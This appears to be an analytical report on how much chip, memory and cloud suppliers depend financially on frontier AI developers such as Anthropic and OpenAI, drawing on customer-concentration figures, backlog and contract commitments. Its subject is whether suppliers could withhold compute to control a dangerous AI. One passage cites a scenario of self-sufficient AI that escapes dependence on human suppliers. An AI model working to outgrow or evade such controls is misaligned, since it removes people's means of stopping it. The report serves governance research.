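# How much chip and cloud suppliers depend on a few frontier AI developers, and whether they would refuse to supply them

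## Who supplies frontier AI developers, and what refusing to supply would mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the xAI division of SpaceX. Training such a model and running it for the public requires at least tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Developers buy or rent this computing power, or "compute", from a short chain of suppliers: chip factories, memory makers, chip designers, server assemblers and cloud companies.

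Anthropic alone has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), drawing on the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Orders of that size make developers depend on their suppliers, and may also make the suppliers depend on a handful of developers. This matters for AI safety because many proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on restricting the supply of chips. If a developer's AI became dangerous, would the firms that sell it chips and computing time stop serving it when a government or the public asked them to?

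### From the chip factory to the AI developer

Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia designs its chips but outsources the manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, produces the silicon wafers. TSMC buys its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns, from their only maker, the Dutch company ASML.

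Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and Nvidia buys from all three, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. Nvidia then pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package the product. In periods of growth, it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits, so it can end up paying manufacturers long before anyone buys the finished chip.

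Typically, a server assembler buys the chip from Nvidia, builds it into a server and sells the server to a cloud company. The assembler generally pays Nvidia shortly after delivery, though Nvidia has given some creditworthy customers with large data centres between 90 days and a year to pay. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), or a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. The AI developer pays the cloud company rent, often under a contract that runs for years.

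Broadcom helps turn the design of Google's AI chip, the TPU, into a product and competes with Nvidia for factory capacity at TSMC, as TechSpot has reported. Google pays Broadcom for the chips, puts them in its data centres and rents them to customers, including Anthropic. In 2026, Broadcom also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

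Because many firms buy and resell hardware before it reaches its user, a supplier's accounts may not show clearly who its customers are. A *direct customer* is the firm that the supplier invoices. The *end buyer* is the firm that uses the hardware, whether it owns or rents it. *Customer concentration* is the share of a supplier's revenue that comes from its largest customers, and companies normally report it for direct customers.

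Constellation Research's *Nvidia's 10Q filing sets off customer guessing game* (2024) reports that one direct customer brought in 13% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue and another 11%. Nvidia did not name them, and the analyst could only guess that they were the server makers Dell and Supermicro. Even a correct guess would not have identified the companies that used the chips, because the two server makers might serve hundreds of end buyers between them, or mostly one. The direct category has also widened since 2024, when cloud companies counted as indirect customers. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026 lists both cloud companies and "AI model makers" among the firms that may buy from it directly.

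*Backlog* is revenue that customers have contracted for but the supplier has not yet earned. Company accounts often call it "remaining performance obligations". It matters most for cloud companies, because they sell years of service in a single contract. Much of what Anthropic has promised to spend is part of its suppliers' backlog.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX all buy AI chips for their own models, and most of them also rent computing capacity to competitors. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply Anthropic. SpaceX owns Nvidia chips and trains the Grok models through xAI. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's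 and could learn about its business from what it rents. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

Cloud companies' other ties to AI developers complicate any refusal to supply them. A cloud company that competes with a developer has a commercial reason to cut it off, whatever the state of the developer's safety work. If the cloud company also owns shares in the developer, it has a reason to keep supplying it. When a developer runs its models in its own data centres, no outside cloud company can cut it off. Anyone who wanted to stop Google from training a model on its own machines would have to deal with Google itself or with suppliers further up the chain, namely Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers. Those suppliers could hold back parts for new machines but couldn't stop Google from using the ones it already has.

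### Three ways to withhold, and how fast each would bite

A supplier can refuse new sales, stop deliveries that a customer has already ordered, or switch off capacity that is already running.

Refusing new sales would take the longest of these to have an effect, since the developer keeps every chip it has. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia sells, at about five to seven years. The refusal would hurt the developer well before its chips wore out, though, because its plans assume growth. In a May 2026 analysis of the chip shortage, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that developers who cannot get enough compute limit customers' usage, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product (CNAS 2026). Developers can still buy some chips in that shortage,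 so a complete refusal would presumably have the same but more severe effects over months, while the developer could still run any dangerous model that already existed.

Stopping deliveries that a customer has already ordered works faster and hurts the supplier more visibly. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20 products that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for purchases it had committed to make from its own suppliers. A developer whose deliveries stopped might have a finished building with power but no servers to put in it. The H20 case shows that a supplier can halt deliveries within weeks when a government orders it to, but the buyers were foreign and Nvidia had no choice.

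Switching off running capacity would affect a developer almost immediately. Cloud companies control this option because they operate the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged it "highly feasible" for a provider to revoke a customer's access, since providers control their hardware both physically and through software and already close accounts in this way. Providers could also slow a customer's workloads or stop a single suspicious job. In 2024, however, a provider could not single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud company worried about one model might therefore have to cut off the whole account, including the ordinary services that run on it.

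A supplier's contract may not let it cut off a developer as quickly as it technically could. Either side can end the deal between SpaceX and Anthropic with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. A developer can also reduce its dependence on any one supplier. Partly for this reason, Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at different cloud companies. If one provider cut it off, Anthropic would lose capacity, perhaps a great deal, but it could keep working with the others.

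### Requests, orders and laws

The risk a supplier takes by refusing a customer depends on who wants the refusal and what authority they have. A supplier cannot be fined for ignoring a request that has no legal force, and may breach its contract with the customer by granting it. When a settled law requires the refusal, the supplier faces penalties for disobeying and can tell the customer that it had no choice. A binding order of doubtful legality is harder to handle. The supplier can be penalized for disobeying it, but a court might strike it down, so the supplier has to decide whether to obey, sue or delay.

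The US government has used both formal rules and informal pressure to control Nvidia's exports. In October 2023 it announced licensing rules based on performance thresholds. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have required licences for Nvidia's data centre products worldwide, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule. In April 2025 it notified Nvidia that H20 exports would need a licence. It licensed some H20 sales that August, and officials "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% or more of the revenue. No published regulation required the payment, so on paper this was perhaps only a request. But a company that needs its next licence from the same government has good reason to treat such an expectation as closer to a requirement.

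Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. A provider that wanted to act on an outside warning could then cite its contract with the customer as legal grounds, even if no law required it to act.

### Can the rest of the world stop an AI project?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, for four reasons. Large data centres are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can stop others from using them, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a finished model. People can count chips and measure what they do. And a very small number of companies control several steps of chip production. Sastry and colleagues proposed using these properties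 to see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce rules, including by withholding compute from those who break them.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, published a month later, gave the enforcing role to cloud companies. It compared them with banks, which must check their customers' identities and block illicit payments, and with airlines, which must refuse boarding in certain cases. Its worked example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the general argument does not rely on that order. The argument does require providers to be willing to act, and the rating of "highly feasible" covered only the technical means. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that close ties between cloud companies and AI firms complicate oversight, and responded that the rules should also cover compute that a company supplies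 to itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a later treaty proposal, likewise has compute providers refusing service to unlicensed firms, and it concedes that such methods depend on the providers cooperating with the authorities.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, an essay for Forethought, Davidson (2025) asked whether a leading AI country could come to produce more than 99% of world output after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. One objection the essay considers is that no country is self-sufficient, with chips as the main example. Another comes from its growth model, in which a country that starts with less than half of world output cannot outgrow the others as long as they keep trading among themselves. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, so an embargo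 against that whole bloc would be weaker than one against a single country. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought that even a small nation could pull ahead with a big enough head start in AI, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo, so even on that view refusing to supply it could still work.

Refusing to supply AI developers might not work forever. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive and grow without people, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. Such systems would run their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots, as Cotra explained in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. An AI project needs human suppliers until such systems exist, after which people would have little left to withhold.

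One reason to doubt that suppliers would refuse frontier AI developers is that they need these customers too. This argument seems to come less from safety researchers than from investors and companies' disclosures to shareholders. Sequoia Capital's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* points out that every factory TSMC builds for Nvidia leaves TSMC more exposed to swings in Nvidia's demand. Anthropic told investors that the Broadcom loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as Dina reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026). An obvious one is that Broadcom would put its own loan at risk if it stopped supplying Anthropic. Sastry and colleagues found the concentration of suppliers useful for governance, but the customers are concentrated too. By their count, only tens of organisations develop AI at the frontier, so a supplier that loses one has few others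 to replace it.

The strength of the reply depends on where the supplier is in the chain. Although Sequoia emphasizes exposure, it thinks TSMC holds all the leverage over Nvidia. As long as Nvidia and Broadcom both want more capacity than TSMC can provide, TSMC can sell the wafers it withholds from one to the other. But TSMC's direct customers are the chip designers, so it would struggle to refuse Anthropic without refusing Nvidia or Broadcom, unless those companies agreed to control who buys their chips. A cloud company can cut off a single developer the same day, but it is also the supplier that a competitor can most easily replace, and it may be left with a data centre it built for that developer.

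## What chip and memory makers' accounts show

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about their largest customers, so part of a chip supplier's dependence on its customers is public. These disclosures cover only direct customers and usually don't name them.

### The 10% rule

The US accounting standard on business segments, ASC 280, requires a company to report any single customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, including the amount and which segments made the sales. Firms under common control count as one customer, so orders from a buyer's subsidiaries are added together. The standard does not require the company to name the customer. Until 2020, a separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule did if losing the customer would seriously harm the company. The commission then replaced that rule with a more general duty to describe dependence on certain customers.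 TSMC and the Korean memory makers follow an international standard that has much the same 10% test and also does not require the customer's name.

The accounts don't show customers that make up less than 10% of revenue, or end buyers that get their hardware through other firms. If one AI developer used a fifth of a chipmaker's output but bought it through four server assemblers that each took 5%, the chipmaker would have no customer large enough to report.

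### Nvidia's largest direct customers

No customer reached 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2023, according to *三家客户贡献44%营收，英伟达越来越依赖大客户了*, 龙's Chinese-language account of an analysis by the news site The Information. The later annual figures come from *Segment Information* (2026), a note in Nvidia's annual report, and the other figures come from its quarterly filings.

| Period | Direct customers at 10% or more | Combined share |
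| --- | --- | --- |
| Year to January 2023 | none | – |
| Year to January 2024 | 13% | 13% |
| Year to January 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | 34% |
| Year to January 2026 | 22%, 14% | 36% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% | 44% |
| *Single quarters* | | |
| August to October 2024 | 12%, 12%, 12% | 36% |
| February to April 2025 | 16%, 14% | 30% |
| May to July 2025 | 23%, 16% | 39% |
| August to October 2025 | 22%, 15%, 13%, 11% | 61% |
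| February to April 2026 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% |
| May to July 2026 | 16% | 16% |

The annual figures rise every year, but the quarterly ones fluctuate, partly because large orders arrive irregularly, when a new product ships or a customer's building is ready. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists four customers above the disclosure threshold between August and October 2025, but only two over the first nine months of that financial year. Nvidia also warned in the filing that the customers listed might not be the same ones as in earlier periods.

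Much of the remaining change comes from the 10% reporting threshold itself. The listed customers' combined share appears to fall from 54% in the April quarter of 2026 to 16% in the July quarter, but the half-year figures show a much smaller fall. Three customers bought about $28 billion, $27 billion and $23 billion of Nvidia's products over the half-year. Only one customer reached 10% in the July quarter, so every other customer bought less than $9.6 billion that quarter. Any customer below the threshold in July that still reached $23 billion or more for the half-year must have bought over $12 billion in the April quarter, enough to be listed then. The one customer listed in July bought about $15 billion that quarter. It must also be the largest customer of the half-year, since no other could have reached $28 billion, so it bought about $13 billion in the April quarter.

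The same three companies' combined share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 54% in the first quarter to roughly 35% in the second. Two of them slipped just under 10% in the second quarter, so the July list left them out and made it look as if Nvidia had one large direct customer instead of three.

### Who these customers are

The usual guess is that they are server assemblers. The Information suggested that Dell or Hon Hai (Foxconn) might be among the three, because both build Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them. 龙 reports that it thought Google and Amazon unlikely, because they also use many chips they design themselves. Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX are also major buyers.

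Judging by Nvidia's own figures, Hon Hai was probably not one of its three large customers in the April 2026 quarter. Nvidia sorts its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. Subtracting the July quarter from the half-year leaves about $12.0 billion for all Taiwanese customers in the April quarter, or 14.7% of revenue. The smallest of the three large customers accounted for 16%, so none of them can have been Taiwanese. Customers from China and everywhere else outside the United States bought even less, so all three must have been American. Hon Hai could be among them only if Nvidia counts one of its US subsidiaries as a separate American customer. The largest customer in the year to January 2026 can't have been Taiwanese either, because it accounted for 22% of revenue and all Taiwanese customers together accounted for just under 20%. Hon Hai could still have been the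 second largest that year, at 14%.

Dell passes this test, though not perfectly. Its sales of AI servers doubled to $16.4 billion in its second quarter, 龙 reports. If Dell was the customer that bought about $15 billion from Nvidia in the July quarter, it spent almost as much on Nvidia's products as it took in from AI server sales. It may have been buying for servers it had not yet sold, or it may instead have been one of the two customers just under the threshold.

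Third, some of the large direct customers may be hyperscalers that buy from Nvidia themselves and hire an assembler to finish the servers. This is consistent with Nvidia's statement in its filings that some direct customers use outside integrators "to complete their build".

If the 16% customer is Microsoft or Meta, Nvidia would know exactly whom it was refusing to supply and what that would cost. If the customer is Dell, cutting it off would hit every company that buys servers from Dell, and the developer Nvidia meant to stop could try another assembler.

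Assemblers still handle much of the trade. Nvidia reported that customers headquartered in Taiwan bought $27.0 billion of its products in the July 2026 quarter, more than twice as much as in the previous quarter. Most of this hardware probably goes to users outside Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026, and 86% in the October 2025 quarter alone.

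### Hyperscale buyers and the rest

Since early 2026 Nvidia has also split its data centre revenue by type of buyer, to separate large cloud customers from the rest (Fortune, 2026). The "Hyperscale" category covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The other category covers AI clouds (roughly, the neoclouds), industrial firms, enterprises and governments that build their own AI capacity.

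In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia earned revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Hyperscale buyers accounted for $60.1 billion of that and other data centre customers for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $8.2 billion came from products such as PCs, game consoles, robots and cars.

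So 52% of Nvidia's revenue came from a category that probably has fewer than ten important members. That share is a better measure of dependence than the 10% list, because if six companies had split the $60.1 billion equally, each would have accounted for 8.7% of revenue and Nvidia would not have had to report any of them.

Nvidia has inadvertently revealed the approximate size of one such buyer. In mid-2026 it moved an unnamed company into its Hyperscale category because the company's business model had changed, and it recalculated earlier quarters to match. The difference between the old and new figures is the revenue tied to that company, which was about $5.2 billion (6% of the total) in the April 2026 quarter and about $4.7 billion (10.6%) a year earlier. The only direct customers Nvidia reported for that earlier quarter accounted for 16% and 14% of revenue, so the company must have received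 at least some of its hardware through other firms. A user of more than a tenth of Nvidia's output was therefore almost certainly missing from the list. The timing would fit SpaceX, which began renting computing capacity to Anthropic at about the time of the move, but this is a guess.

Nvidia presents the split as evidence that its customers are becoming more varied. Its finance chief stressed that about half of the data centre business comes from beyond the hyperscalers. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, called the August results the "toughest rebuttal yet" to people who see an AI bubble. The figures give Nvidia's claim some support. Revenue from the non-hyperscale group almost tripled in the year to October 2026, while hyperscale revenue grew by about 70%, so the hyperscale share of data centre revenue fell from roughly 69% to 56%.

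But the second category is defined by who owns the chips, and it includes neoclouds, which rent out their chips, often to the same AI developers that the hyperscalers serve. In its filing for the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia (2026) estimated that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia also said that some indirect customers each accounted for 10% or more of its revenue, but it did not say how many there were or how much each contributed. Estimating how much of the revenue ultimately comes from each AI developer requires evidence beyond these accounts.

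### A concentration index

Economists often summarize a list of percentage shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of their squares. A company with a single customer scores 100², or 10,000, and a company with thousands of tiny customers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large customers extra weight, so one customer at 20% adds 400 points, while two at 10% add a total of 200.

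For the half-year to July 2026, Nvidia's three large direct customers contribute

16² + 15² + 13² = 256 + 225 + 169 = 650.

The other 56% of revenue came from customers that each had less than 10%, but their exact shares are unknown. If they were all tiny, they would add almost nothing and the index would be about 650. They would add the most if five had just under 10% each and a sixth had the remaining 6%, which comes to 5 × 10² + 6² = 536. The index therefore lies between about 650 and 1,190, the same concentration as if Nvidia had sold equal amounts to between 8 and 15 customers.

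The disclosed shares don't prove that concentration has risen, though a rise is by far the most likely reading, since the top three customers alone now account for 44%. No customer reached 10% in the year to January 2023, so the index then could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost 1,000, which overlaps with the 2026 range.

American competition authorities use the same index to judge mergers and treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is a poor test of Nvidia's customer list, which looks unremarkable against it, because the authorities measure how sellers share a market and Nvidia's figure describes only direct customers. If three assemblers each bought 15% of Nvidia's output and all those chips ended up with one developer, the assemblers would add 3 × 15² = 675 points to the index of direct customers, but the developer would add 45² = 2,025 to an index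 of end buyers. If the assemblers instead served hundreds of small firms, the index of end buyers would be lower than the direct one.

The index also treats customers as independent of each other. Nvidia's largest customers are mostly buying computing power for advanced AI, so a loss of confidence in AI could lead them all to cut back at once. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* also pointed out that some large buyers may reduce their purchases over time, and Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX are all developing their own chips. The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 mortgage crisis, has also named Nvidia's customer concentration as a major risk.

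### What losing a large customer would cost Nvidia

Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make the product. If it had lost its largest direct customer in the July 2026 quarter and sold none of those chips to anyone else, it would have lost about $15.4 billion of revenue and $11.5 billion of gross profit, or about 18% of its $63.7 billion operating income that quarter. Shareholders would probably have considered that a terrible quarter, but Nvidia would still have had about $52 billion of operating income. Losing all three large customers for the half-year would have cut its operating income by about half.

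These are worst cases. Nvidia said in the July filing that it was short of supply, and a company that can't meet demand can sell other buyers at least some of the chips it withholds from a developer. Refusing would then cost Nvidia much less, perhaps little more than the expense of rearranging deliveries.

Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers make it more exposed than its sales figures suggest. Its commitments for supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The products it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so at that rate the commitments would cover more than three years of production. Nvidia placed these orders expecting its customers to keep growing. If a government told it to stop supplying one of them during a shortage, other buyers could probably take the parts. If the ban came during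 a slump or covered several developers, Nvidia could be left paying for components nobody wanted. This happened on a far smaller scale when the US government restricted its H20 chip in 2025.

Nvidia's other businesses also provide much less of a cushion against a fall in data-centre sales than they used to. Data centres brought in 78% of its revenue in the year to January 2024 and 93% in the October 2026 quarter. The other 7% came from everything else it sells, including the gaming graphics cards it first became known for.

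### TSMC, Broadcom and the memory makers

The other chip suppliers differ mainly in how much they sell outside AI. Most of the customer shares below date from 2024 or 2025, before much of the recent growth, so they probably understate how much these suppliers depend on AI today.

TSMC's largest customer brought in about 22% of its revenue in 2024 and its second largest about 12%. TSMC doesn't name them, but analysts generally take them to be Apple and Nvidia, respectively. The order may well have changed since, given that Nvidia's revenue grew by 65% in the following financial year. Apple is valuable to TSMC because its orders, mostly for phone and computer chips, don't depend on the fortunes of AI developers, and because it can use some of the advanced factories that make AI chips.

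Broadcom's largest direct customer, a distributor, accounted for about 28% of its revenue in the 2024 financial year. That share alone reveals very little about who uses the chips, but Broadcom also estimated that its five largest end customers accounted for about 40% of revenue that year across all sales channels. Nvidia gives investors no such estimate. Broadcom also has a large software business, which would keep earning money if the company stopped supplying an AI developer.

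Among the memory makers, SK Hynix seems the most exposed to one buyer. One customer, which the Korean press took to be Nvidia, accounted for about 27% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. SK Hynix makes little besides memory, so it has no phone or appliance business to offset a loss of memory sales. It also sells memory for ordinary computers and phones, and can shift some production towards them. Micron is also a memory specialist, but its sales have been more spread out, and its ten largest customers have provided about half of its revenue in recent years.

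Samsung is at the other end of the range. It sells phones, televisions and household appliances as well as memory, and its largest customers have long included Apple and big telephone companies. Wallstreetcn reported in August 2026 that Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers. Samsung could lose all of Nvidia's orders and still keep most of its revenue.

Samsung's memory division could still depend heavily on a buyer that barely shows in the group accounts, because a company applies the 10% test to its whole revenue. If a division brings in a quarter of that revenue, a customer that buys 30% of what the division sells accounts for only 7.5% of the total. Samsung as a whole could refuse an AI customer more easily than SK Hynix could, but its memory division may be about as reluctant as SK Hynix to do so.

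## What cloud companies' accounts and order books show

Cloud companies rent computing power directly to AI developers, so their dependence is easier to trace than a chipmaker's. Microsoft discloses its revenue from OpenAI, which was $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog is about three times its share of revenue. The revenue share is a guide to what Microsoft would lose at once if it stopped serving OpenAI, and the backlog share is a guide to what it would lose over the following years.

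### How backlog turns into revenue

In April 2026 Anthropic signed a contract to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon over ten years. A contract like that can add its full value to a backlog at once, but it brings in an average of only $11.0 billion a year. A developer's share of backlog will therefore usually exceed its share of revenue if its contracts run longer than other customers'. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that its backlog had an average duration of two years. By January 2026, after a very large OpenAI contract had been added, the average was 2.5 years, according to statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the earnings call.

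A cloud company is paid only as it delivers the capacity. It has to build the data center, connect the power, install the chips and hand over the machines, and any of these steps can run late. Microsoft said in late October 2026 that some of the computing capacity it rents from other firms was behind schedule, as Sean noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

SB Energy, a SoftBank company building data centres for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, is an extreme case. In September 2026 it reported a backlog of about $439 billion, 2,057 times its 2025 revenue, and expected to earn only about $1 billion of it within two years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SB Energy's description of the figure as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". Investors seem to have discounted the backlog heavily. SB Energy reportedly postponed its share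 sale because they would not accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted.

Companies also define backlog differently. Amazon counts only contracts with original terms longer than one year. Microsoft's headline figure covers all its commercial customers, so it mixes AI computing with office software and LinkedIn subscriptions. CoreWeave starts from the figure that accounting rules require and adds other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts.

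The size of a single company's reported order book can depend as much on the date as on the definition. Nscale, a British neocloud, reported $103.4 billion of "total contract value" at the end of August 2026. Two months earlier, its backlog under accounting rules, including lease payments, was $58.4 billion. Between those dates, Nscale signed agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, which could account for nearly all of the $45 billion difference.

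Backlog can also understate dependence. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. Suppliers earned revenue from those deals, but such short contracts add little to a backlog, and Amazon's measure would exclude them.

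Disclosure rules make a large customer in the backlog easy to miss. The 10% test for reporting a customer applies to a single year's revenue, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, while the rules require only a total for backlog. A developer could account for half of a supplier's future orders and not appear in its accounts until the deliveries began.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy

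Anthropic's commitments are better documented because it had to describe them to sell shares to the public. It left the total blank in the first version of its prospectus, filed in October 2026. In an amendment on November 2, it reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it raised the total to $900.9 billion in another amendment on November 10. Both totals are far above the $542 billion to $567 billion that Forlini took from the October version.

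The amended prospectus gives the minimum amounts Anthropic must pay three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. The figures for OpenAI come mostly from its suppliers' filings and announcements, but the size of its Oracle contract comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report.

| Supplier | Anthropic's minimum | OpenAI's commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | no published figure |
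| Amazon | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $138 billion, mostly over eight years |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
| Oracle | no published figure | about $300 billion over roughly five years |
| CoreWeave | no published figure | up to $22.4 billion |

Anthropic's three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion. Much of the rest presumably goes to SpaceX, neoclouds and the owners of data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists contracts with the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale, a $50 billion building programme with Fluidstack and a long lease from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner.

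The minimum a customer commits to spend is usually smaller than the reported deal. In May 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed reports that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. Anthropic's prospectus commits it to $121.3 billion over a little more than seven. Anthropic also expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, but left that out of its table of obligations. If everything goes to plan, Google could receive between $246 billion and $271 billion, of which Anthropic has guaranteed less than half. The guaranteed amount is also still changing, and rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the first prospectus and the amendment.

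Relatively little of this money is due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That implies an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, two thirds more than in the first year. Suppliers that could drop Anthropic today with fairly little loss of revenue may find it much harder to do so in 2029.

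Whether suppliers are paid in full depends on Anthropic's own sales. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic then had about $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover the next year's commitments twice over. Its ability to meet later commitments is less certain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic is bound to its cloud suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

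OpenAI's commitments in the table total about $710 billion. In September 2026, OpenAI expected to spend roughly $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in the year. The two totals are close partly by coincidence, since some of the contracts run past 2030 and suppliers have already delivered part of what OpenAI ordered.

### One developer at a time

Each of the four largest cloud companies has had a quarter in which its backlog rose by roughly the value of one contract with one AI developer. Oracle's rose by $317 billion between June and August 2025, the quarter before news of its OpenAI contract broke. Microsoft's rose by $233 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Alphabet, Google's parent company, added about $220 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic signed its Google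 contract. Amazon's rose by about $132 billion in the quarter when it signed a contract with Anthropic. Other customers also signed contracts in these quarters, so the matches are not exact, but the backlogs would have grown much less without these four deals.

**Microsoft** gives the fullest account. Its *Investor Metrics* put its backlog at $392 billion in September 2025, $625 billion in December and $678 billion in June 2026. The backlog then stopped growing, and was $677 billion in September 2026, according to the company's *FY27 Q1* results.

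OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog in December 2025, or about $281 billion. By mid-2026 its share was roughly a third, or about $226 billion. Deliveries alone can't explain a drop of $55 billion in six months, because OpenAI brought Microsoft only $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. Either "a third" is a loose rounding or the two companies changed what OpenAI had committed to. The share also fell because other customers ordered more. Anthropic's minimum commitment adds up to another 7%, so the two developers together probably make up about 40% of the backlog.

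OpenAI's share of Microsoft's current revenue is smaller but is growing quickly. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the September 2026 quarter, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous financial year. That figure includes payments under a revenue-sharing agreement as well as cloud fees, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had revenue of $33.2 billion that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). OpenAI therefore provided at most about 30% of Azure's revenue, and probably somewhat less. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills, up from $6 billion in June.

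**Oracle** had a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August 2026, 9.9 times its revenue in the financial year to May. If its OpenAI contract is still worth about $300 billion, it makes up around 45% of that backlog. Oracle doesn't publish OpenAI's share of its current revenue, but the share is probably modest because most of the data centres for the contract are still to come. Once they are running, OpenAI would owe Oracle about $60 billion a year, compared with Oracle's total revenue of $67.4 billion in the 2026 financial year.

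**Amazon** reported a backlog of roughly $578 billion in September 2026 for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), up from $496 billion earlier in the year. Anthropic's minimum equals 19% of this. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with AWS, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion. Together these would make up another 24%. So the two customers probably account for over 40% of AWS's backlog, about the same share as at Microsoft.

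Amazon doesn't disclose how much of its current revenue comes from either developer. Anthropic's accounts show that its bill for compute and infrastructure from all suppliers was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to Amazon, it would have been less than 6% of Amazon's revenue, which averaged $179 billion a quarter in 2025.

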